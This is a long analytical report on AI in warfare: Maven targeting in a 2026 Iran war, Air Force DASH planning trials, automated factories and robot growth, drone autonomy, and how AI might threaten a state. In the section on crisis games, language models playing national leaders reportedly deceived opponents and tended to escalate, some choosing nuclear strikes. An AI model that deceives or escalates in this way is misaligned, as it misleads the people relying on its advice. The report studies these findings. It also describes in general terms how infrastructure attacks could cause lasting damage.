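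In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. An exercise is easier than a war, but the difference in staff is a hundredfold, so the gain could be much smaller in war and still be large. CSIS also repeats an anonymous official's claim that image recognition increased targeting speed tenfold and language models added a further fivefold increase, but no published test supports either number.

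The head of the agency that analyses America's satellite imagery has said that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If 20 people split the checking, each would have 72 seconds per target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that as such tools become normal, armed forces risk giving up human consideration to gain speed.

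The American air war against Iran in early 2026, Operation Epic Fury, was Maven's largest test. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying that forces used the system to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Classified use of the system rose 89% from one month to the next, and users used about 20 billion tokens on one day.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, which looks like an overstatement. On the main opening day of bombing in Iraq in March 2003, the United States and its allies fired about 500 cruise missiles, in addition to air strikes, without Maven. The pace against Iran also fell after the first day, and the whole campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. Staffs usually choose the opening targets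 of a war well beforehand, so the first day is a poor guide to how fast AI can find new ones.

A strike on the first day of the war killed at least 175 people at a school beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports critics' claims that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. It is unclear from public evidence whether AI contributed to this strike, but a faster targeting process leaves people less time to notice that a building's use has changed.

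The war also exposed a weakness in planning. Stanley said afterwards that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Choosing targets quickly is of limited use if the staff can't tell whether the missiles will last. The Pentagon is now adding supply, budget and readiness data, modelling and simulation to Maven, which would bring it closer to being able to plan a campaign.

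Logistics staff had already begun to improvise with AI tools. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports an interview with the AI chief of Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands. Engineers sat beside the officers on duty and tried to deliver a first version of each requested tool within 24 hours. One tool summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. The command also reportedly did some real replanning on a small scale, using AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the operation. About half of the 33 tools remained in use. All of these figures come from one official.

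### Which commercial models took part

The Pentagon has confirmed that Maven supported the strikes on Iran and that it can draft possible courses of action, but declined to give Breaking Defense any examples from the war. The Pentagon also confirmed, in Stanley's sworn statement to a federal court in Mississippi, that Maven runs a version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

News outlets disagree about what else that statement says. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes Stanley as crediting Maven with enabling forces to use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and separately praising the efficiency Grok made possible. Common Dreams reads the figure of 2,000 targets as a claim about Grok itself. eWeek's reading fits better with how Maven works, since a language model is only one part of it. The government submitted the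 statement to support its side of a lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress the model's importance.

The evidence that Anthropic's Claude played a role comes from press reports. CSIS says that Anthropic's models have powered Maven's language functions, and cites reporting that American forces used Claude through Maven in Iran and through another Palantir system in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's former president. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, treat Central Command's use of Claude against Iran as established. That use is plausible because the Pentagon had given itself six months to remove Claude after its dispute with Anthropic and had few other models ready on classified networks. American forces may have used both models at different times or for different jobs.

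None of this shows that a commercial model planned an operation. No published record reveals what Claude or Grok wrote, how much an officer changed it, or whether a commander adopted it.

### Trials against human planners

The US Air Force has published results from experiments called DASH, which compare AI tools with military staff on the same problems. In the first experiment, in summer 2025, the AI tools reportedly made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

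In DASH-2, people and AI tools planned strikes on a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. People using their usual methods wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, as a general explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, so the AI saves no time compared with the 16 minutes people took to write their three.

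The official account, published by Air University, the Air Force's education centre, says the software was as accurate as the human teams. The two accounts are compatible if the people also made plenty of mistakes. The official account also says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander could read 300 options, so the software would also have to choose a few to show. Developers had only two weeks to build these tools, and in one case a small change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

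DASH-3, held in Las Vegas that September, gave staff from the United States, Canada and Britain broader problems, such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a disabled warship drifting at sea. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best AI tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those people produced. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the AI tools needed less than a minute.

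The experiment favoured the software in several ways. Henley compares the best of several tools with the people's general performance, so an average tool might have had a much smaller lead. The organisers deliberately put the staff under pressure and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the winning tool had first reorganised the data and reworded the text so that its software could process them. The organisers announced the effects of weather, such as closed airfields or delays, by hand.

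Even so, officers at war often face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and the people forgot or misremembered details that the software kept. The result is good evidence that AI can help an overloaded staff with short tactical problems. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

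A later DASH experiment, which ended in September 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes findings about workload and buying software quickly, but includes no new comparison of plan quality. The Air Force had built its own software for running competing companies' tools together, and it designed the experiments so that successful tools could move to classified networks. Future improvements may therefore be harder for outsiders to follow.

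Thunderforge is meant for a higher level of command. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI in March 2025 to build this prototype, in which AI agents help staff write plans and test them in simulations. Its first users were to be the American headquarters for the Pacific and for Europe, which prepare for possible wars with China and Russia. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36% cut in planning time, a figure that nobody has independently checked and that measures only speed. The claimed cut is much smaller than the Air Force's gains, perhaps because a large headquarters spends much of its time waiting for information, negotiating with other commands and getting approval.

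The public evidence supports the following division of labour between AI and American staffs.

| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Assists by summarising reports and combining data on one map | Interpret the order and the political limits |
| Courses of action | Performs the drafting in trials; assists in Maven | Check, correct and complete the options |
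| War-gaming | Assists in prototypes such as Thunderforge | Play the enemy and judge the result |
| Comparison and choice | Assists by ranking options for single strikes | Choose |
| Orders | Assists by passing on strike orders | Write and approve the full set of orders |
| Targeting | Performs detection and proposes weapons | Confirm targets and authorise attacks |

### Chinese systems

Chinese researchers are working on the same steps. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander", which took the top command role in computer war games. The researchers had confined it to the laboratory. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a system based on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds,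 a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.

The Xi'an claim implies a speed-up of 3,600 times, but it doesn't include any measure of the assessments' quality. Spending 48 hours on 10,000 scenarios allows a person about 17 seconds for each, which is too little for careful staff work. No public source shows the PLA using a planning system on Maven's scale. The PLA has an unusual reason to want one, because it has not fought a major war since 1979 and has few commanders with combat experience. For the same reason, it would have to judge such a system mainly by exercises and simulations.

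### What crisis games with language models show

Much of the public alarm about AI and war comes from another kind of experiment, in which language models play national leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, now several generations old, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally chose nuclear attack.

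Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more demanding set of games with newer models and published the results in February 2026 as *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The models used deception and reasoned about what the other side believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly passive in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

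Payne had earlier doubted that AI would be good at this kind of thinking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites his view that AI's reliance on pattern recognition makes it poorly suited to tasks that need empathy and an understanding of context. In his example, an AI that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. His later games weaken the claim that models cannot reason about an opponent's mind, but they don't rule out that models miss what frightened leaders care about.

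The games reveal little about planning skill, because a player who chooses "limited strike" from a list doesn't have to find the tankers, allocate the missiles or notice that a port is too shallow. The opponents were also models, so a winner may only have been good at beating other models. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline, which suggests that a game's rules can matter as much as the model's own tendencies. In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found broad agreement but significant differences over particular actions. A ministry can use such comparisons to check whether a model's advice is unusually aggressive before the model drafts anyone's options, but not to check whether a plan would work.

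### A milestone that would be hard to dismiss

In its trials, the Air Force counts a course of action as valid if forces could carry it out, so a valid plan can still lose. A more convincing milestone would be a complete AI-written campaign plan that beats an expert staff's plan in independent tests.

The plan would have to cover several weeks of fighting by more than one service, including supplies and what to do if the opening moves fail. The rival staff would need experience of the region and their usual data, time and software, because beating tired people on an unfamiliar problem would repeat the weakness of DASH-3. Commanders would then carry out both plans, without knowing which came from the AI, against a capable enemy team free to act as it chose. Neither the developer nor the headquarters that wanted to buy the system should choose the scenario or judge the result.

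The last condition matters because armed forces have interfered with their own exercises. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. If an AI's plan won under such rules, the win would be very weak evidence that the AI could plan well.

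One victory would not be enough either. If the two plans were equally good, the AI would still win at least eight of ten games about 5% of the time by chance, and at least 15 of 20 about 2% of the time. Each game could occupy dozens of officers for a week, so even ten would be expensive. A computer can cheaply simulate the campaign thousands of times, but the AI may then find a plan that works only because of a mistake in the simulator, such as ships that never run short of fuel. A sensible test would use simulation to look for weaknesses in the plans and games against human opponents to confirm the result.

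No publicly known test compares AI with human staffs at planning military campaigns. AISI has spent years building ranges to measure AI's hacking ability, but no public body does the same for campaign planning. A human baseline is also getting harder to define because American staffs already use Maven, an AI system. It may soon be more useful to compare officers who can overrule the AI with officers who cannot.

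### Would anyone notice?

Advocates of a halt to superintelligence research doubt that military planning will provide an effective warning, because the armed forces have adopted AI gradually and in secret and because success makes officers want more of it. The American record mostly supports them. A lieutenant in DASH-3 told Henley that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools, although she rated some of their output as only "about 80% solutions". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Stanley said after the war that his biggest fear was whether his department could keep up with demand for computing, not the adversary. An official with that worry is unlikely to treat the next improvement in AI as a reason to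 slow down.

Military planning AI is not completely secret. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson recalls an unclassified demonstration of Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps in about 2023. Officials and Palantir have since described the system at conferences, partly to win money and customers for it. British and Canadian officers took part in DASH-3, so their ministries had first-hand information about it. The quality of the plans is still secret, and that is what an agency would most need to know.

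The opposing view is that a lopsided victory in combat would be unmistakable. The best precedent is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed much of a large Iraqi army while losing a few hundred soldiers. The result shocked Chinese commanders into rewriting their strategy for high-technology wars. A panellist at an event held by CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, argued that the Iran war had a similar effect, because the scale and pace of the AI-assisted strikes showed other militaries how useful the AI systems are.

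However, it is harder to tell why a side won than that it won. Historians still argue about the causes of the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War. Stephen Biddle has argued that precision weapons and sensors can't by themselves explain the coalition's low losses, and that Iraqi mistakes let superior American skill and technology have their full effect. A brilliant plan would be even harder to identify from outside, because the loser can't see which options the winning staff rejected. If a state with better aircraft beats a weaker one, the victory can be explained without AI. The evidence of AI planning would be much stronger if the weaker side won, or if one side kept anticipating moves that its opponent had thought secret.

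There is no agreement that the Iran war was a victory. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power failed yet again, with or without AI. A foreign general could accept both Arquilla's verdict and the panellist's, and conclude that AI helps an air force hit targets very quickly but not identify the ones that would win the war. The war probably made AI targeting conspicuous to every serious military, but it drew much less attention to AI planning.

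A general staff would learn more from its own exercises, where it knows both plans, but it would not learn from them whether a rival has the same advantage. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. If two states each trusted their own exercise results, both could go to war expecting to win.

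## Would automated factories warn early or late?

Factories occupy land, draw power and take deliveries every day, so automated manufacturing should be the easiest of the four capabilities for a rival to observe. It may also be the last to arrive, because AI has so far improved much faster at work done on a computer than at physical work.

### What counts as an automated factory

A *low-staff factory* uses machines in place of most production workers. The extreme version is a "dark factory", which can run with the lights off because nobody works on the floor. Japan's Fanuc has run one since 2001, where robots assemble other robots and can reportedly work unattended for up to 30 days. China's Xiaomi opened a highly automated plant in Beijing in 2024 that it says can make ten million phones a year. People still design the products and repair the machines.

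In an *AI-run factory*, an AI system makes the decisions that engineers and managers used to make, such as how to lay out the floor, when to run each machine and where to buy parts. The factory could still employ thousands of people for manual work. Its main military value would be flexibility, since a plant that makes car parts might switch to making drone motors in weeks instead of months. Companies use AI for some of these decisions, but none has publicly shown a factory where AI makes all of them.

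No country has a *self-expanding industrial base*, a network of mines, power stations, component makers and assembly plants in which robots do nearly all the work, including building more robots and factories.

Low-staff and AI-run factories bring one-time gains. A plant saves on wages or gets more out of its machines, and then its output levels off. In a self-expanding industrial base, each year's output adds to the workforce that produces the next year's, so only this kind of automation could shift the balance of power between states within a few years. Fanuc's robots have been building robots for 25 years without any such effect, because the company makes only as many as it can sell and depends on suppliers who employ people.

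### How fast could robots multiply?

If a country has *N*₀ robots and the number doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it has:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If a stock of one million robots doubles every year, it reaches about a billion in ten years. A stock that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 20% a year, that is every 3.8 years, and the million robots become only about six million in ten years. The growth rate soon matters more than the starting point. If a country had four times as many robots as its rival, but its stock grew 20% a year while the rival's doubled, it would lose its lead in under three years.

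Robots can't multiply unless everything they depend on grows too. For a whole industrial base, let *s* be the share of output that goes into new equipment and buildings, *v* the value of the existing ones in years of output, and *d* the share of them that wears out each year. Then:

*g* = *s*/*v* − *d*

The formula works only if every new machine has someone or something to operate it. Human workforces grow slowly, so extra machines soon bring smaller returns. Capable robots would remove that limit. The round numbers below illustrate how much difference they could make.

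| Case | *s* | *v* | *d* | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich economy today, roughly | 20% | 3 years | 5% | 1.7% | 42 years |
| Robot workforce, most output reinvested | 80% | 3 years | 5% | 22% | 3.5 years |
| The same, with machines running three times as long | 80% | 1 year | 15% | 65% | 1.4 years |

A factory that works one shift, five days a week, uses its machines for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Robots could run them for 120 hours, which would triple output but also wear the machines out faster.

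The formula treats all equipment as interchangeable, but in practice the scarcest input can hold back everything else. If a robot maker can double its supply of every part except precision gears, and gear output grows 20% a year, robot output also grows 20% a year until designers find a way to use fewer gears.

Several inputs could play this role. New mines for copper or for the rare earths in motor magnets often take more than a decade to open. Factories need electricity, and buyers of large transformers may wait years for delivery. Machine tools, which cut and grind metal parts, are needed to make other machine tools, and the most precise ones come from a few companies, mainly in Japan and Europe. Robots also need actuators, the units of motors and gears that move their joints. Elon Musk has said that almost all the components of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, are new and have no established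 supply chain, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. People with the skills to install production lines and find out why they stop are also scarce, though an AI that guided less experienced workers might make up for some of the shortage.

### Robots in 2026

The most complete robot statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the world's stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate the stock doubles every eight years. Popa's (2026) *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* reports that factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025, up from 254,000 in 2015. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, and the United States came second with almost 38,500. IFR forecasts steady rather than explosive growth,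 with worldwide installations rising about 7% a year from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

China's stock has grown faster. According to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), it doubled within three years, passing 1 million in 2021 and 2 million in 2024. The doubling time may be a little longer, since IFR does not say how far past 1 million the stock was in 2021. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, which would have increased its stock by about 17% if no old robots had gone out of service. Even at that rate, the stock would take more than four years to double.

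People still far outnumber robots in Chinese factories. China has 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, or one for every 60 people, according to The Robot Report. Germany has 449 per 10,000 and South Korea has 1,220. Asia as a whole has 131, about half of Western Europe's 267, according to IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026). IFR does not count dark factories, so evidence of how many exist comes mostly from companies' announcements.

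Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a few programmed movements. Humanoid robots could matter more for a self-expanding industrial base because they might do jobs designed for people, including repairs. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 and reports that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* quotes IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, as saying that many buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI. Carmakers were trying out humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per company.

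Other counts are higher, partly because IFR leaves out robots under 140 cm tall. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cites a figure of 14,400 for Chinese makers alone in 2025. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 for the same period, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Its data are also the source of the 97% figure in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

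The two research firms seem to disagree about what the robots do. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint, whose breakdown appears in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), puts industrial manufacturing at 12.8% and entertainment at 33.6%. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that perform at shows or greet visitors. By Counterpoint's figures, fewer than 3,000 humanoids went to factories in six months. Shipments are doubling about every six months, but people still build most of the robots and often operate them.

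### Drone production

Figures for drones are much less reliable, because many come from governments at war. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as capacity, which may explain why independent estimates are lower. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* cites analysts who think Ukraine built roughly 4 million drones in 2025, including naval ones, and is on track for 5 or 6 million in 2026. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, predicts 8 to 9 million in 2026 of small FPV ("first-person view") drones alone, which a pilot steers through a video headset.

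TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* gives a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year for Russia. TechRadar also puts China's output at about 2 million, mostly civilian models for beginners, but does not say who made the estimate. This figure understates China's military potential, since Ukrainian and Russian drones rely heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics.

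The United States publishes no total for drone production. The US Army told Reuters in late 2025 that it was acquiring about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million over the following two to three years. The Pentagon has also started buying from Ukraine, and UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* reports an additional order for 1,320 strike drones.

Zelensky's first drone production target, set at the end of 2023, was a million a year. Ukraine exceeded it using workers who assembled mostly imported parts in workshops. An agency therefore cannot infer advanced automation from fast growth in output alone.

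### The case for an industrial explosion

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would take over managing factories while humans did the manual labour, and that robots would soon afterwards do everything. He had once thought that robotics would hold AI back, but later saw it mainly as a software problem that automated AI researchers could solve. He imagined self-replicating robot factories spreading across the Nevada desert, and an economy growing 30% a year or more, quite possibly doubling several times a year. An economy growing 30% a year would be less than four times its original size after five years, while one doubling twice a year would be about a thousand times its original size.

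Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, develop the idea in more detail in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps telling them through an earpiece which bolt to tighten. The second brings autonomous robots and factories that can reproduce themselves. In the third, industry becomes able to build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, and think the argument for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason may be that AI research needs computers, which software cannot build, while an industrial base can make more of all its own equipment.

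Forethought also interviewed the physicist Damon Binder about how fast such an economy could grow if labour were free. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, such as the ore, coal and electricity that go into steel. From these purchases, he estimates that the whole system would take roughly a year to produce a copy of itself, and he considers that conservative, even with heavy regulation. He argues that raw materials are no hard barrier and that a fast-growing economy would use cheap, disposable infrastructure, because a building that lasts 50 years is a poor investment if the same resources could double in one year.

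Sceptics can object that Binder's estimate takes the hardest step, free labour, as given. The estimate would apply only once industry had robots that could do every job in the chain, including repairing one another. An input-output table also records averages, which can hide a single part that only two companies know how to make. Some steps take a long time however many robots work on them. A chip factory usually takes several years to build and bring up to full production, and engineers learn much of what they know about running it by making mistakes.

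The usual reply is that industry moves much faster in wartime. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, equivalent to doubling production every year. In early 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars, and carmakers switched to making tanks, engines and bombers. Binder thinks competition between states would likewise make it hard for any country to hold growth down.

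However, the American economy as a whole grew by only about three quarters over the same four years. Aircraft makers expanded mainly by taking workers, aluminium and buildings from other uses, and their output rose only about 12% in 1944, when there was less left to take. The war effort shows that a determined government can redirect industry very quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that a whole industrial base could double every year.

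Even so, converting existing factories might be enough on its own for a frightening start. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, and a humanoid robot weighs perhaps a twentieth as much as a car. A converted car industry would have enough steel and aluminium for tens of millions of robots a year, though it might not have enough actuators. On this evidence, a few fast doublings are more plausible than ten in a row.

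### What outsiders could see

A country attempting this would leave many traces, most of which have other possible explanations.

| Sign | What it could show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New plants, with many lorries arriving but few workers' cars | The roof hides what the plant makes |
| Electricity use | Factories running day and night | Data centres and smelters also run day and night |
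| Trade data | Rising imports of machine tools, gears or magnets | A country that makes its own imports little |
| Component orders | Which companies are expanding, and how fast | Front companies and stockpiling |

An agency would learn most by comparing the signs. Employment rises with output in an ordinary boom, but in a self-expanding industrial base, output, construction and power use would rise while employment stayed flat or fell, in mines and parts factories as well as assembly plants. An agency could also learn from which industries install new robots. Popa reports that China's metal and machinery industry, whose products include the parts and tools that robot makers need, installed 78,700 robots in 2025, up 44%. Subsidies or a recovery in orders could explain a single year's increase, but several such years without new hiring would be much harder to explain.

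Captured or purchased machines can provide an independent count of a factory's output. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942, their method gave 327 tanks a month and conventional intelligence gave 1,550. German records later showed 342. If the highest of *k* serial numbers is *m*, and the numbering starts at 1 without gaps, a good estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. An agency that recovered ten drones, the highest numbered 8,000, would estimate that the enemy had made about 8,800. A modern manufacturer can defeat the method by numbering its products at random, but many overlook the serial numbers on the motors and circuit boards they buy.

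Some of the evidence is public. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a published five-year plan that makes robotics central to Chinese industry and directs AI research towards physical uses. But Beijing can also withhold information. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the Chinese government had stopped publishing hundreds of statistical series.

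American officials already treat Chinese robots as a security problem. In late July 2026 Washington banned imports of some humanoid and four-legged models, citing national security and cyber security, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. Those grounds suggest that officials were at least partly worried about what the robots might record or transmit. The ban does not show that they had considered how fast the robots' makers could expand.

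If a country's stock of robots began to double every year, its rivals would have some time to notice. One million robots would become 32 million after five years. That is only 3% of the billion the country would have after ten years, but more than six times the number of industrial robots in the world today. The stock would double again during each year a rival spent arguing about the evidence.

### Why factories may lag behind software

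By the time these signs appeared, AI would probably have passed several milestones in software. Language models learned from a vast amount of existing text, but no comparable record exists of how much force to use when pushing a cable into a socket. Companies have to collect such data with real robots, which is why so many humanoids go to research and data collection. A coding agent can also try thousands of solutions overnight without breaking anything.

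Factories also need robots to be very reliable. A robot that performs one task every 30 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time fails about once every 50 minutes. A plant with 1,000 such robots would have 1,200 failures an hour, and if each took a person two minutes to fix, they would keep 40 people constantly busy. At 99.99% reliability, one person could handle all the failures with time to spare. Many impressive demonstrations show only that a robot can complete a task once, which is weak evidence that it could work unattended.

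Factories could still change sooner than this implies. The first phase Forethought describes needs no advanced robots, because AI could begin by directing human workers. A country with many factories and workers might gain more from that than the country with the best AI. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to artificial general intelligence but win the race to industrial dominance. An agency that watched only the leading AI companies might miss this industrial growth.

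### Better software for existing drones

A military shock could come much earlier from better control software for drones that armies already own. An FPV pilot often loses the radio link just before impact, because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a hill. Software that recognises the target in the camera image can steer the drone for the last few hundred metres without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. No controlled trial supports these figures, and manufacturers benefit from high ones.

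If the figures are roughly right, software that raises the success rate from 15% to 75% would increase hits as much as a fivefold increase in drone production. Five million drones would hit 3.75 million targets instead of 750,000. Hitting that many at the old rate would take 25 million drones, more than even Zelensky's target for annual production. The software could also reduce the need for pilots, because one person usually flies one FPV drone at a time but might supervise ten if they only had to approve targets.

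Drones have already changed the war in Ukraine without much of this autonomy. Firsov says Russian assault groups, which once had dozens of people, now often have only a few. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 800,000 verified targets with drones in 2026, though TechRadar notes that outsiders can hardly check such figures during a war.

A software improvement would leave hardly any of the signs that reveal a new factory. A developer could write it in an ordinary office, and an army could install it on thousands of drones within days if their processors were powerful enough. Many cheap drones lack such a processor, so an unusual order for small computing modules might give some warning. More often, soldiers would notice first, when their jammers no longer stopped the drones. If they recovered an unexploded drone, engineers could examine its chips and perhaps its code, but by then the other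 side could have used the advantage in a major offensive. The software would not give a drone more range or a bigger warhead, and defenders could still use nets, guns and interceptor drones. It would therefore probably hurt an army in the field before it endangered a whole state.

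## What would AI have to do to threaten a state?

AI would threaten a state if it helped an attacker end the state's independence or its ability to defend itself. An attacker could try to do this by shutting down vital services for weeks, destroying the state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, seizing power from within, or building a technological or industrial lead too large to resist. Better drone software might win a battle, but losing a battle rarely has either effect.

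Countries with nuclear weapons are much harder to threaten from outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, gives Russia as an example. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States has little power over Russia on any issue Russia would risk nuclear war over. A country with no nuclear weapons, and no ally willing to use them on its behalf, lacks that protection. In September 2023 Azerbaijan had no advanced AI, but with more soldiers and better drones it took about a day to defeat Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway Armenian region with its own government and army. The region's government then dissolved itself.

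### Shutting down vital services

An attacker has to break into the many separate systems that run a country's electricity, water, payments and communications, and stay undetected until it can strike them all at once. It then has to do damage that lasts for weeks and use the disruption to force a surrender or invade successfully.

AI would help most with the break-ins, which take a lot of skilled labour. Mitre (2025) of RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked American senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers as good as the best 1%. He warned of "wonder weapons", sudden inventions that give a decisive advantage to whoever has them first. His example was a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit so many flaws that the enemy could not strike back through cyberspace, though it would still have its missiles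 and aircraft.

Making the damage last is the hardest step. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, engineers restored power within hours by operating switches by hand. To keep the power off for weeks, an attacker would probably have to break machinery. Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that this is possible by wrecking a large diesel generator with commands sent to its circuit breakers. A country that lost dozens of its biggest transformers at once could wait years for replacements. But equipment and safety devices differ from plant to plant, so the attacker has to prepare separately for each one. An AI could prepare attacks on hundreds of plants at once, which no cyber command has the staff to do, but no public test measures whether a model has this ability.

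Governments also tend to survive such disruption. In 2022 a criminal gang crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems for weeks, and the president declared a national emergency, but nobody overthrew the government. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power stations since October 2022, but Ukraine has not surrendered. A long blackout therefore threatens a state mainly when an army is ready to invade during it. A small country with one power company and few spare parts is the most vulnerable. Attacking a nuclear-armed state would be much riskier. In 2018 the United States explicitly left open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure.

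### Disarming a nuclear power

A state's *second-strike force* is the nuclear weapons it could still use to retaliate after an attack. While a state has one, attacking it with nuclear weapons is suicidal. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, describes three ways to undermine this force. An attacker could destroy every weapon in a surprise attack (a "splendid first strike"), cut the links between the leaders and the weapons, or shoot down whatever the victim launches.

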